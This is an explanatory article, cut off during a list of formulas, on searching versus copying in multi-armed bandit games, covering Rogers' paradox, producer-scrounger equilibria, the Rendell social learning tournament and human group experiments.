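# Social and individual learning in multi-armed bandit games: human experiments and what they imply for cooperative learning agents

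## The bandit problem and the choice between searching and copying

A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice among options whose average payoffs the player does not know at the start and must learn by trying them. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. The player faces a row of machines, each with its own odds, and chooses which lever to pull on each turn, so the options are called "arms". The statistician Herbert Robbins gave the problem its usual modern form in 1952. Statisticians, economists, biologists and computer scientists have since used it to model decisions such as which treatment the next patient in a clinical trial should get and where an animal should forage.

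Much of this work studies a single player. But people choosing a restaurant or a crop usually have some idea of what their neighbours have chosen. When several people play the same bandit, each must also decide whether to search for a good arm or copy someone who seems to have found one. Copying spares a player the search, but it is useful only if somebody searches. Researchers have therefore had groups play the same bandit to see how much each member searches and how much the group earns.

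### One player and an unknown arm

*Tutorial 1* (Wu and Toyokawa, 2025), a teaching notebook on social learning experiments, describes a farmer who plants either wheat or potatoes each year. One crop has the higher average yield, but every harvest also varies by chance, so a single bad year with wheat is weak evidence that potatoes are better. The farmer must choose each year between exploring, which means planting a crop to learn its yield, and exploiting, which means planting the crop that now looks best.

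Whether an untried arm is worth pulling depends partly on how many rounds are left. Suppose a player knows an arm that pays 6 coins every round. A second, untried arm also pays a fixed amount every round. The player does not know this amount, which is 10 coins with probability 0.3 or 2 coins with probability 0.7. Pulling the untried arm brings 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 coins on average, so a player with one round left should take the 6. With more rounds left, the player can pull the untried arm once, learn what it pays, and then keep whichever arm is better. Over T rounds, this earns 7.2T − 2.8 coins on average, compared with 6T from staying with the known arm. With two rounds left, that is 11.6 coins against 12, so the player should stay with the known arm. With three rounds left it is 18.8 against 18, and with ten it is 69.2 against 60, so the player should try the other arm.

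The usual measure of a strategy is regret, the total payoff lost compared with always choosing the best arm. After T rounds, regret equals T times the best arm's mean payoff minus the player's expected total payoff. In the example, the player who never tries the unknown arm loses an average of 1.2 coins every round, while the player who tries it once loses an average of 2.8 coins in total, however long the game lasts.

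Laboratory bandits are harder than this because the payoffs are noisy. In the 30-armed game in *Human Collective Intelligence under Dual Exploration-Exploitation Dilemmas* (Toyokawa, Kim and Kameda, 2014), the best arm paid between 75 and 225 points and the worst arms between 0 and 150, so a player learned little from one pull. An exact solution exists for a lone player when the arms don't change and future payoffs are discounted at a constant rate. The mathematician John Gittins showed how to compute an index for each arm so that always pulling the arm with the highest index is optimal. People use rougher methods. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* (Morishita and Suzuki, 2026), a review of the psychology and neuroscience, distinguishes random exploration, in which noise in the choice sometimes leads a player to an arm that looks worse, from directed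 exploration, in which the player favours an arm because its value is still uncertain.

### When payoffs change

In a restless bandit, the payoffs change over time, so knowledge goes out of date. The best-known version comes from *Why Copy Others?*, in which Rendell, Boyd and colleagues ran a computer tournament between learning strategies. The bandit had 100 arms, a few with high payoffs and most with low ones, and each arm's payoff had a fixed chance per round of being replaced by a new random draw. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* reports a later tournament that used the same kind of environment, on the grounds that it resembles real problems in which many actions are possible, few bring high rewards and conditions keep changing.

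When an arm's payoff can change, knowledge of it loses value over time. If the payoff changes with probability p per round, an arm last seen paying s has an expected payoff of a + (s − a)(1 − p)^k after k rounds, where a is the average payoff of a fresh draw. *Interactive Restless Multi-armed Bandit Game and Swarm Intelligence Effect* (Yoshida, Hisakado and Mori, 2015) used a version in which a was about 1.68. In that version, an arm last seen paying 8 has an expected payoff five rounds later of 5.4 if p = 0.1 and 3.8 if p = 0.2. Somebody therefore has to keep exploring in a restless bandit, whereas a player in a stationary one can explore early and then stop. Regret in a restless bandit is measured against whichever arm is best at the moment.

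### Learning from other players

Individual learning, which some sources call asocial learning or "innovating", means finding out about arms through one's own search. Social learning means finding out about them from other players. Its simplest use is copying, which means choosing an arm because another player chose it. The two kinds of learning differ in the information they provide as well as in what a player gives up to use them. In Yoshida and colleagues' game, for example, a player who searches learns an arm's current payoff, while a player who observes learns its payoff from one round ago. This delay matters more when payoffs change faster.

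What a player can see of the others makes a large difference, and three kinds of information need keeping apart.

The simplest social information is which arms other players choose. Choices don't reveal payoffs, so an observer has to infer that an arm others keep returning to is probably good. In the example above, an observer who sees only choices cannot tell after one round whether the unknown arm paid 10 or 2, and must wait to see whether the player who tried it chooses it again.

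Seeing others' payoffs lets a learner judge an arm sooner, from a single observation, even if only one person has tried it. When payoffs are noisy, however, the learner needs many observations. McElreath, Bell and colleagues (2008), in *Beyond existence and aiming outside the laboratory*, point out that strategies guided by others' payoffs spread good behaviour but require more information. A payoff is also of little use unless the observer knows which arm it came from. Suganuma, Naito and colleagues (2025), in *When to stop social learning from a predecessor in an information-foraging task*, showed one set of participants a predecessor's payoffs without the choices behind them. These participants could learn how rich the environment was, but not where the high payoffs were.

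Ratings, such as the five-point scores on shopping sites, are indirect evidence about an arm because they report what another player chooses to say about it. Toyokawa and colleagues give two reasons for caution. The first is that people use the scale differently, so one person may give a 4 where another would give a 3. The second is that a player can give a false rating without losing any payoff, whereas misleading others through a choice requires pulling a bad arm and accepting its lower payoff. Players also have a motive to mislead, since talking others out of a good arm may lead them to explore other arms on the player's behalf.

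### Why a group meets the problem twice

Two players face the arms from the example with two rounds left, and each can see what the other earns. If one tries the unknown arm while the other stays on the known one, both know by the second round which arm is better. The searcher can expect 11.6 coins and the watcher 13.2, for a total of 24.8. If neither searches, each gets 12, for a total of 24. A search would benefit the pair, but neither player has reason to make it, because the searcher bears the whole cost and the watcher gets part of the benefit. With ten rounds left, searching raises even the searcher's expected earnings, but each player would still prefer that the other do it, because the searcher expects 69.2 coins and the watcher 70.8.

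Toyokawa and colleagues call the dilemma "dual" because it arises both within and between people. Each person has to divide their time between exploring and exploiting, and is also tempted to let others do the exploring. Ants and honeybees largely escape the second conflict, since their reproductive success depends on the colony's. Among unrelated people, knowledge about the arms resembles a public good, which everyone can use whether or not they helped to supply it. Kameda and Nakanishi, in *Does Social/Cultural Learning Increase Human Adaptability?*, borrow two terms from research on foraging animals: "producers", who do the searching, and "scroungers", who use what producers find.

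In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. This makes it stable, but it may not be good for anyone. In the two-round example, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to stay on the known arm, since a player who searches earns less whatever the other does.

The collective optimum is the set of strategies that maximizes the collective payoff, which is the sum or average of what all members earn. In the example, exactly one player searches at this optimum. *Optimal Learning Dynamics of Multi Agents in Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* (Nakayama, Nakamura and colleagues, 2020) calls it the Pareto point. Economists usually call an outcome Pareto-optimal if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. That condition is weaker, and everyone staying put also meets it in the example unless the players leave it to chance who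 searches.

In the economic models that Morishita and Suzuki review, self-interested players who can see one another's results together explore less than is best for the group. Whether people do the same in experiments depends partly on how the experiment is designed.

### Four experimental designs

In games descended from the Rendell tournament, a player does one of three things each turn: search for an arm, observe other players, or earn from an arm already known. A player who searches or observes earns nothing that turn. Because the moves are separate, researchers can count searches and observations without guessing what a player was doing, then compare the proportion with one calculated from a model, as Nakayama and colleagues did with groups of three students. The separation is somewhat artificial, since pulling an unknown arm in an ordinary bandit gives both information and a reward.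 Nakayama and colleagues' rules also make copying fail whenever nobody in the group knows the good arm. They chose this rule to keep wrong information out of the model, but it also prevents their game from showing herding, where members follow each other onto an arm and stay there whether or not it is good.

In simultaneous play, everyone pulls an arm in every round and sees for free what the others chose in the round before. Toyokawa and colleagues had groups of five play 100 rounds this way, with a number on each arm showing how many members had just picked it. This design is closer to real life, and herding can occur, but researchers have to infer from the choices who explored. Toyokawa and colleagues count a choice as exploratory if it is not the arm that has earned that player the largest total so far. A player who copies a neighbour's arm for the first time is therefore counted as exploring.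 So is a player who switches to an arm averaging 150 points after twenty rounds on one averaging 90, and stays there, for about the next twelve rounds, because the old arm still has the larger total. The measure therefore counts some copying, and some sensible sticking with a better arm, as search.

In a smaller variant, two people take turns at one screen. In *Decision-Making in a Social Multi-Armed Bandit Task* (2019), student pairs played an "ice-fishing game" with three holes that yielded a fish 30, 60 or 90 per cent of the time, and each student also played it alone. Comparing each student's results in the two games controls for differences in talent, though practice in one game may carry over to the other.

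Kameda and Nakanishi put a price on individual learning. In each round, their participants guessed which of two nests a rabbit was in and earned 30 yen if they were correct. They could pay 15 yen for a hint from an imperfect "search machine", and those in groups saw three other members' latest guesses for free. This design makes producers and scroungers easy to tell apart and lets the experimenter vary the price of searching; in some sessions the hint was free. The task is related to the bandit problem but is not strictly one, because players weren't told immediately whether a guess was right and so could not learn from their choices. Any result about how many people search is also specific to the price charged, and natural settings have no posted price for searching.

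In one-way observation, the participant watches a predecessor or a computer player who cannot watch back. Suganuma and colleagues fitted a learning algorithm to 91 earlier players and gave every participant a demonstrator with the median settings, in effect an average person with a head start of fifteen trials. *The Role of Intelligence in Social Learning* instead used recordings of two real participants from an earlier experiment, one with a high score and one with a low score on Raven's test of abstract reasoning. In *Whom do we prefer to learn from in observational reinforcement learning?*, participants saw a partner's choice and its outcome before each choice of their own. Because the experimenter can change one piece of information and hold the rest constant, this design is ideal for finding out what people take from that piece.

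An experiment that controls the social information participants receive cannot show how copying affects a group. The demonstrator explores the same amount no matter how many people copy it, so an additional copier does not leave anyone else worse off. In a live group, an additional copier can mean one fewer searcher, which leaves everyone with less to copy. McElreath and colleagues note that controlling social information excludes population-level effects in general. Only designs in which participants affect each other can measure how copying changes the collective payoff.

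Not all four designs meet that requirement. Yoshida and colleagues' game has separate moves for searching, observing and earning, but its human player competed with 120 programmed agents that had finished their rounds beforehand. The player could learn from the agents but not influence them, so the game measures how well a person exploits a crowd, but not how the crowd fares.

Experiments with live groups have their own drawbacks. Members of a group share a history, so for many purposes the unit of evidence is the group rather than the person. Toyokawa and colleagues' 140 group members, for example, amount to 28 independent cases. These experiments also need a comparison with people playing alone. Toyokawa and colleagues had 54 solo players, and Kameda and Nakanishi had 84. Nakayama and colleagues ran only groups, so they can say how close people came to a calculated optimum, but not whether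 the same people would have earned less alone.

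## Rogers' argument that copying need not raise the average payoff

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, showed that people who can learn from each other won't necessarily do better on average than people who can only search alone, even if searching carries a large penalty and copying carries none. Rogers, an anthropologist, was writing about evolution. Many researchers assumed that if natural selection produced the capacity for culture, then culture must raise average fitness, which is roughly the number of offspring an individual can expect to have. Rogers described an imaginary species, the "snerdwump", in which natural selection makes copying common but leaves the average animal no fitter than if none of them copied. Later writers call this result Rogers' paradox. The argument also applies to a group playing a restless bandit if we replace fitness with payoffs, and natural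 selection with players switching to whatever earns more.

### The premises

Snerdwumps live in an environment with two possible states, each calling for a different behaviour. In every generation there is a fixed chance of a disturbance, after which the two states are equally likely. Some snerdwumps are individual learners, who find out the current state and always behave correctly, but finding out reduces their payoff. The others are imitators, who avoid this reduction by copying the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation.

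Rogers assumes that an individual learner's payoff is constant. It depends on how much the learner loses by searching and gains by behaving correctly, but not on what others do.

An imitator's payoff depends on how many others imitate. When imitators are rare, almost everyone they could copy is an individual learner, so their information is usually only one generation old. If the environment changes slowly enough, they earn more than individual learners, whose payoff is reduced by searching. When everyone imitates, nobody checks the environment, so the information gets older each generation until it is worthless. Imitators then earn less than an individual learner would.

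As imitators become more common, their payoff falls from above the individual learners' payoff to below it. Selection favours whichever type earns more, so the mix shifts until both earn the same. But individual learners earn the same however many imitators there are, so at this point everyone earns what they would in a population of only individual learners.

The age of the copied information explains how fast the imitators' payoff falls. Let p be the share of imitators and u the chance of a disturbance in each generation. An imitator's behaviour goes back to a search k generations ago with probability p^(k−1) × (1 − p), and the chance of no disturbance since then is (1 − u)^k. Summing over k, the chance that an imitator's information is still current is (1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u)).

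### A worked example

Suppose a bandit has two arms, one paying 10 coins and the other nothing. Before each round there is a 20 per cent chance of a disturbance, in which a coin toss decides again which arm is the good one. A searcher pays 2 coins to find the good arm, so earns 8 coins a round. An imitator pays nothing and picks the arm that a random player picked in the last round. If that choice originated with a searcher, the imitator earns 10 coins when there has been no disturbance since the search, and 5 on average when there has been one, the same as guessing.

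| Share of imitators | An imitator earns | A searcher earns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 9.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 25% | 8.75 | 8.00 | 8.19 |
| 50% | 8.33 | 8.00 | 8.17 |
| 62.5% | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 80% | 7.22 | 8.00 | 7.38 |
| 100% | 5.00 | – | 5.00 |

The population settles at 62.5 per cent imitators, a stable mix that researchers call the producer-scrounger equilibrium. If there are fewer imitators, a searcher can earn more by imitating, and if there are more, an imitator can earn more by searching.

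*Does Culture Evolve?*, an online chapter that recomputes Rogers' graph, points out that the average payoff does rise while imitators are still few. In the example, it peaks at about 8.21 coins, when 37 per cent of players imitate. But at that point an imitator earns 8.58 coins and a searcher earns 8, so more players start imitating. Each new imitator makes the information a little older for the other imitators and has no reason to take their loss into account. The best mix for the group is therefore not stable. Nakayama and colleagues calculated the same kind of gap between the best mix and the stable one for a restless bandit.

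Making the environment more favourable to copying doesn't raise the average payoff. If the chance of a disturbance falls from 20 to 10 per cent, the share of imitators rises to 83 per cent, which cancels the benefit, and everyone still earns 8 coins.

Copying does, however, reduce the share of players on the good arm in each round, from 100 per cent when everyone searches to 87.5 per cent at the equilibrium. This loses the group an average of 1.25 coins per player, exactly what it saves on search. Copying would therefore look harmful in an experiment that measured only accuracy, and useful in one that measured only the cost of search.

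### Letting searchers copy

Rogers takes it as given that culture has helped people to live almost everywhere, and asks which feature missing from the model explains this. The paper lists four candidates. Imitators in the model don't favour successful individuals when choosing whom to copy, and they don't favour better behaviours when choosing what to copy. Nobody improves on what they copy, and nobody chooses between searching and copying according to how good the available information is.

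Kameda and Nakanishi report that Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, concluded in 1995 that the argument is logically correct as long as the only benefit of copying is that imitators don't have to search themselves. To raise the average payoff, copying must also benefit the players who search.

So improving the imitators alone does not raise the average payoff. Suppose the imitators in the example can recognise searchers, and each looks at three random players and copies a searcher if one is among them. Their information is now fresher at any given mix of searchers and imitators, so more players imitate. The share of imitators rises from 62.5 to 85.5 per cent, and everyone earns 8 coins again. Kameda and Nakanishi make the same point about imitators who consult several people and follow the majority. Wu, Dale and Hawkins (2024), in *Group Coordination Catalyzes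 Individual and Cultural Intelligence*, list selective imitation and switching between strategies among the mechanisms that make social learning beneficial. In a large population of the kind Rogers describes, though, selective imitation raises the average payoff only if the players who search can use it too.

*Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) proposes a strategy of copying first and searching only if the copied behaviour is unsatisfactory. In the example, a population of players using this strategy is on the good arm in every round. The good arm changes in one round out of ten, since half of the disturbances leave it where it was, so each player pays for a search one round in ten and earns 9.8 coins on average. A pure imitator among them would earn 9 and a pure searcher 8, so neither can spread. Enquist and colleagues found that the strategy always does better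 than pure copying and usually better than pure searching. It is also stable, except when copying is very inaccurate, when the environment changes very often, or when copying costs much more than searching.

The gain is larger when searching can fail. *Model 18*, an online tutorial that simulates both models, gives searchers a 50 per cent chance of finding the right behaviour, which adds 1 unit of fitness to a baseline of 1. Searching reduces fitness by 0.2, and the environment stays the same with probability 0.9. With only searchers and imitators in the population, about 83 per cent end up as imitators, and average fitness is no higher than the searchers' 1.3. When the simulation includes critical learners, they take over almost completely. Their average fitness is about 1.87, because about 91 per cent of them have the right behaviour. Critical learners pass discoveries on, and only those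 whose copying failed have to search, whereas a searcher's discovery is lost when that searcher dies.

All this assumes that a player can tell whether a copied behaviour is wrong before settling for it. In a bandit, a player can usually check an arm only by pulling it, which uses up a turn and reveals little if payoffs are noisy. Suppose that each check in the example costs 1 coin. In a population of only critical learners, each would then earn 8.8, and an imitator who never checks would earn 9. Such imitators spread until they make up a quarter of the population and everyone earns 8.75. If a check costs 1.6 coins, everyone earns 8 again. Critical learning therefore solves Rogers' problem only if checking costs little, because players can free-ride on checking just as they can on searching.

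Deffner and McElreath, in *When Does Selection Favor Learning from the Old?*, found that dividing the population into age classes does not by itself resolve Rogers' paradox.

### When copying lowers the average

In Rogers' model, imitators do no lasting harm to the average payoff, because the number of searchers recovers whenever it falls too low. This requires a well-mixed population. In *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009) put 6,400 simulated individuals on a grid, where each could copy only its eight neighbours and its offspring replaced one of those neighbours. When searching greatly reduced an individual's payoff, imitators took over almost the whole grid, even though the average payoff fell below that of a population made up only of searchers.

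This happened because the two types competed only where they met. An imitator next to a searcher gets fresh information without searching and out-reproduces the searcher, so the border keeps moving into the searchers' territory. Behind the border, imitators copy each other and their information goes out of date, but no searchers are left there to replace them. If a mutation produces a new searcher among them, its neighbours immediately copy it and do better than it. When Rendell and colleagues made survival depend on payoff as well, populations shrank, and some died out.

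The result depends on where offspring settle. When individuals copied their neighbours but their offspring could settle anywhere on the grid, the outcome was the same as in a well-mixed population. The simulated individuals also kept one strategy for life, whereas a person whose earnings are falling can start searching again. For human groups, the model's warning applies mainly to settings where people adopt their neighbours' way of learning along with their choices.

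Pure copying could also raise the average payoff on the grid. This happened when there were few possible behaviours and searching carried a large payoff penalty, and it depended on offspring starting with their parent's behaviour. Successful parents have more offspring, so there was more good behaviour nearby to copy. In a related case, where searching was also unreliable, pure copying beat strategies that combined copying with search. A copied behaviour was then likely to give a reasonably good payoff even if it was not the best one, so searching was not worth the penalty.

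Combining the two kinds of learning also resolved the paradox on the grid in most of the other conditions. Rendell and colleagues compared critical learners with "conditional social learners", who search first and copy only if the search fails. If all wrong behaviours are equally bad on average, both strategies succeed equally often and differ only in the payoff lost to learning. Copying first loses less when the payoff lost by searching times the chance that copying works exceeds the payoff lost by copying times the chance that searching works. This is usually true when copying reduces the payoff only slightly and everyone faces the same conditions. Searching first does better when conditions vary from place to place, because a neighbour's behaviour is then often wrong for the individual who copies it.

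### Where is the rabbit?

Kameda and Nakanishi tested the argument on people, using the game in which players guess which of two nests a rabbit is in. They introduced the game in *Cost–benefit analysis of social/cultural learning in a nonstationary uncertain environment* (2002), where they found that producers and scroungers coexisted at a stable ratio. An experiment in *Social learning as an uncertainty-reduction strategy* (Nakanishi, Kameda and Shinada, 2003) also supported the prediction of a stable ratio. Neither result shows whether groups earn more than people on their own, so Kameda and Nakanishi compared the two in a second study (2003).

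The task closely resembles a restless bandit but differs from the standard version because players saw only their running totals, every five rounds, so they could not learn from single guesses. The game is therefore a fairly direct test of Rogers' argument about who bears the burden of gathering information, but it provides little evidence about how people explore by trying arms.

Three hundred students at Hokkaido University played 60 rounds, either alone or in groups of six. The rabbit moved in 20 per cent of the rounds. Hints cost 15 yen in some sessions and nothing in others, and a player who relied only on hints would be right about 67 per cent of the time.

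When hints cost money, people in groups bought fewer of them than people playing alone, and the gap widened as the game went on. The groups also became more alike in how many of their members bought hints, as one would expect if they were approaching an equilibrium. Kameda and Nakanishi found that some members tended to buy hints and others tended to rely on what they saw, rather than everyone buying a hint now and then.

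| | Earnings in groups | Earnings alone | Correct guesses in groups | Correct guesses alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint costs 15 yen | 877.5 yen | 841.4 yen | 36.4 | 37.2 |
| Hint is free | 1,263.8 yen | 1,210.7 yen | 42.1 | 40.4 |

Groups earned about 4 per cent more in both kinds of session. Over the whole experiment they were no more accurate than people playing alone. They guessed slightly better when hints were free and slightly worse when hints cost money, though this contrast narrowly missed statistical significance.

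When hints cost 15 yen, players in groups took home more than players alone because they bought fewer hints. Players earned 30 yen per correct guess, so their spending on hints is their total from correct guesses minus what they took home. This comes to about 14 hints per person in groups and 18 alone. Group members therefore saved about 60 yen on hints and lost about 24 yen through worse guesses, which left them 36 yen ahead. In Rogers' model, the saving and the loss cancel out.

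This is weaker evidence against Rogers than it looks, because the hints were overpriced. A player who never bought one and tossed a coin every round could expect 30 correct guesses and 900 yen, more than either the groups or the solo players earned. A hint raises the chance of a correct guess from 50 to 67 per cent, which is worth about 5 yen in that round. It keeps some of its value while the rabbit stays put, but its total value to a solo player is only about 13 yen. In Rogers' model, searching has a net benefit, so a population that searches less loses some of that benefit. In these sessions, solo players lost money by searching, and part of the groups' advantage may be that they bought fewer hints.

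The evidence that earnings differed is also weaker than it appears from the number of participants. The difference was significant at the 5 per cent level, but the test treated all 300 students as independent, when 216 of them belonged to 36 groups whose members influenced each other. The finding that groups bought fewer hints is firmer because that analysis compared whole groups.

The sessions with free hints fit the replies to Rogers better, although the difference in accuracy there is small. Copying could not save players money when hints were free, so the groups' higher earnings had to come from better guesses. A player with a doubtful hint could look at what three others had guessed and go with them. Kameda and Nakanishi think Rogers' model is wrong about people because its individual learners ignore everyone else even when their own evidence is poor, whereas people tend to turn to others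 when they are unsure. They also saw a risk that searchers who listen to others may be misled by imitators with old information.

To find out which effect is stronger, Kameda and Nakanishi simulated populations in which agents differed in whether they searched, how strong their own evidence had to be before they relied on it, and how closely they followed the majority. They compared these with populations that could only search. When searching reduced an agent's fitness by 5.4 per cent of the benefit of correct behaviour, fewer than 5 per cent of the agents who could copy searched, while all of those who couldn't copy did. The population that could copy still had the higher average fitness, and this held across a wide range of search penalties and rates of change.

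The advantage was greatest when search was moderately accurate, and it disappeared when search was perfectly accurate. A searcher who is never wrong gains nothing from other people's guesses, and agents in this simulation, unlike those in Enquist and colleagues' model, could not examine a copied behaviour before deciding whether to search. With perfectly accurate search, the searchers' payoff was constant again, as Rogers had assumed.

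## Why copying beats searching when others choose well

In Rogers' model, imitators do well only because they don't lose payoff by searching. Rendell and colleagues removed this advantage in their computer tournament. Searching and copying each took one turn, and copying was prone to error, yet the best strategies hardly searched. Copying worked because agents mostly used the best arm they knew, so an arm seen in use was usually better than one found at random.

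### The tournament

Rendell and colleagues offered €10,000 for the best strategy for learning in a restless bandit and received 104 entries. Each entry was a set of rules for choosing among three moves, called Innovate, Observe and Exploit. Innovate gave the agent the exact payoff of a random arm it did not yet know. Observe showed it an arm that another agent was using and a rough estimate of that arm's payoff. Exploit earned the agent the payoff of an arm it already knew.

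In the standard conditions, each of the 100 arms had a 1 per cent chance per round of getting a new payoff. An observing agent saw one other agent, and 5 per cent of the time it attributed that agent's payoff to a random arm instead of the one that agent had used.

Each simulation had 100 agents, each with a 1 in 50 chance of dying in every round. A new agent replaced each one that died and usually inherited a survivor's strategy. Survivors that had earned more per round of life were more likely to be the parent. A strategy's score was its average share of the population over the last quarter of a 10,000-round simulation. Strategies therefore won by spreading at the expense of others, whether or not this made the population better off.

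The entries first competed in pairs, with each tested on whether it could invade a population that used the other. The ten best then competed together under many rates of change and copying error. *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) has since adapted the design to language models.

Scoring agents by their average payoff per round favoured those that stopped learning early. Carr, Raboin and colleagues (2012), in *Theoretical and Experimental Analysis of an Evolutionary Social-Learning Game*, point out that an agent that earns 10 in its second round has the same average as one that earns nothing until its tenth round and then gets 50. A young agent could therefore do better by using a mediocre arm at once than by looking for a good one. People paid for their total over a fixed number of rounds have less reason to hurry.

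### How the winner decided when to observe

Two graduate students, Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap, entered the winning strategy, "discountmachine", which came first in both stages. At least 95 per cent of its learning moves were Observe. Its agents could Innovate only if they belonged to the founding generation of a simulation (Fogarty, Rendell and Laland, 2012, *Mental time travel, memory and the social learning strategies tournament*).

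An agent using discountmachine stored the last payoff it had seen from each known arm and how long ago it had seen it. It also estimated how often payoffs changed. It calculated each arm's expected current payoff with the earlier formula for an arm seen k rounds ago, using its own estimates in place of the true values. According to Carr and colleagues, it then compared the value of continuing with its best arm against the value of giving up a turn to learn, perhaps finding a better arm, and using that arm from then on.

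Suppose an arm paid 20 ten rounds ago and the average arm pays 5. An agent that thinks payoffs change with probability 0.01 per round expects about 18.6 from the arm now, while an agent that thinks the probability is 0.1 expects only 10.2. If observing is likely to reveal an arm paying about 15, it may be worth a turn for the second agent but not for the first.

Timing mattered for the other entries too. When average payoffs fell, usually because a popular arm had changed, agents using the ten finalists' strategies increased their learning within three rounds. Weaker strategies were slower or less consistent. In Rendell and colleagues' regression on the first-stage scores, strategies scored higher if more of their learning was Observe, and lower if their agents sometimes waited a long time before first using Exploit. These two effects were equally large. More learning of any kind also lowered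 the score, since agents earned nothing while they learned.

It is less clear how much agents gained from estimating the rate of change. Fogarty and colleagues grouped the entries by how they used memory. The group that predicted future changes or discounted old information had the highest median score and included ten of the top twenty entries. But in the regression, which controlled for how much and when each strategy learned, estimating the rate of change had no detectable effect. Such estimates may therefore have helped mainly by improving the timing of learning.

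### Why an observed arm is usually better than a random one

An agent playing Innovate got a random arm, while an agent playing Observe got one that another agent had chosen to use, usually the best arm that agent knew. Rendell and colleagues call this filtering. By choosing arms to maximize their own earnings, agents also sort the good arms from the bad for anyone watching.

Copying has a large advantage over searching even if each agent knows only a few arms. Suppose payoffs average 10 and follow an exponential distribution, so low payoffs are common and very high ones are rare. The best of n randomly chosen arms then pays 10 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) on average. This is 15 for an agent that uses the better of two arms and 22.8 for one that uses the best of five. An observer can learn of the agent's best arm in a single turn without comparing any arms itself, provided the payoff has not changed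 in the meantime.

Filtering also explains why copying helped even when agents learned nothing about the payoffs of the arms they observed. Another agent's use of an arm was evidence that the arm was good. Rendell and colleagues tested this explanation in simulations where copiers could not benefit from filtering, and copying did poorly. When they changed discountmachine so that it could learn only by Innovate, it finished last among the ten finalists.

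Copying succeeded despite wasting many turns. In the first stage, agents learned no new arm from 53 per cent of Observe moves, nearly always because they already knew the arm they saw. Innovate produced a new arm unless the agent already knew them all, but most of those arms were poor.

This advantage depends on how good searching is. The evolutionary ecologist Richard McElreath told Science News that the tournament defined social learning differently from earlier studies and so might not contradict earlier models. Searching also worked very differently. Rogers' individual learners always find the right behaviour, whereas a tournament agent that searched got one of a hundred arms at random. The tournament therefore shows that copying beats poor searching when other agents choose well, but it is weaker evidence about settings where a search is likely to find something good.

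Searching can be better than copying when payoffs vary widely, even if observed arms are better on average. Suppose a search is equally likely to find an arm that pays 0 or one that pays 200, while an observation always finds one that pays 110. A player who keeps searching needs two turns on average to find an arm that pays 200, and can then use it for the rest of the game. The player loses only the turns spent finding arms that pay 0.

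Carr and colleagues confirmed this by calculating near-optimal strategies for a small version of the game in which observed arms paid 110 on average and searched arms paid 100. When the payoffs of searched arms varied little, the near-optimal strategy almost never searched. When searched arms varied a lot and observed arms varied little, 99.5 per cent of the strategy's learning moves were searches. When both varied a lot, 21.5 per cent were searches.

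In another small version, they computed strategies that searched in some situations, for example when an agent's first observation returned nothing. One of these won about 70 per cent of its games against a program that had placed 15th in the real tournament and almost never searched. Occasional searching may not fully explain the wins, because the losing program was also quicker to settle for poor arms. Agents in this version lived for only four rounds on average, so the result may not carry over to the full game.

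### What heavy copying did to the average payoff

A strategy can spread through a population without being good for it. Rendell and colleagues also tested each finalist in a population where every agent used that strategy, so the agents could copy only each other. The higher a strategy had placed in the tournament, the less its agents tended to earn on average. With some of the lower-placed finalists, agents in these single-strategy populations earned more than agents in a population that mixed all ten strategies.

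The heavy copiers won by using what other strategies found. Kevin Laland, one of the organisers, described them to Science News as "information scroungers". A population that mixed searching with copying could earn a high average payoff, but a pure copier that entered it earned more because it spent no turns on poor arms. Copiers therefore spread, and both searching and the average payoff declined.

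In Rogers' model, copying does not change the average payoff. In the tournament, its effect depended on which strategies were copying. Among the finalists, average payoffs were slightly higher in simulations where more of the learning was social (a correlation of 0.16). Among weak strategies, they tended to be lower (a correlation of −0.71). Agents that copied at the wrong times lost turns and gained little.

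Even the small positive correlation depended on copying errors. Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2011), in *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge*, report that the correlation fell to −0.30 when agents always learned the arm they had observed. Errors made about one observation in twenty produce a random arm, so even agents that never searched explored by accident. Without these errors, a population that learned only by copying ended up knowing almost no arms.

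Errors mattered much less for winning. Discountmachine still came first with errors switched off, but some of the other finalists searched, so its success does not show that everyone in a group should copy this much.

Copying also changed which arms agents used. In simulations where more than about 70 per cent of learning was social, the population as a whole generally knew all 100 arms, but most agents used the same one or two. Rendell and colleagues argue that the unused knowledge helps a population respond when payoffs change. This is plausible for the finalists because they responded quickly when payoffs fell.

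Simpler copiers can get stuck. Carr and colleagues give an example in which agents observe once, search only if there is nobody to observe, and then use the same arm for life. The first agent finds an arm with a payoff of 9, and everyone born later copies that choice. The arm's payoff then falls to 1. Another arm now has a payoff of 8, but nobody finds it because each newborn copies its elders. The population recovers only if the first arm's payoff rises again or everyone dies at once, leaving a newborn with nobody to copy. Filtering fails completely here because each agent knows only one arm and so has nothing to choose between.

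### People playing against 120 programs

Yoshida and colleagues suspected that copying did so well in the tournament because Innovate, the search move, was such a poor alternative. In their version of the game, a search returned either one random arm or the best of ten. They then tested whether people could use copying to earn more than a good solo player.

Sixty-seven students at Kitasato University in Japan each played up to four games against 120 programs. Each game had 103 rounds, three for learning only and 100 in which the player could also earn. Players could remember three arms at a time. Each program had a threshold between 1 and 12 and learned if it knew no arm that paid more than that. When learning, it observed with a fixed probability between 0 and 0.9 and otherwise searched.

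To find good strategies for the player, Yoshida and colleagues estimated what each move was worth over the rest of the game. Let R be the number of rounds left, including the present one, p the chance that an arm's payoff changes in a round, and a the average payoff of a random arm, about 1.68. The expected totals are:

- **Exploiting** an arm that paid s when last seen, k rounds ago: aR + (s − a)(1 − p)^k × [1 − (1 − p)^R]/p
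- **Searching**, when a search finds an arm paying b on average: a(R − 1) + (b − a)(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − p)^(R−1)]/p
- **Observing**, when the arms others used last round paid m on average: a(R − 1) + (m − a)(1 − p)² × [1 − (1 − p)^(R−1)]/p

Yoshida and colleagues divide each total by R to get a payoff per round, which does not change the order.

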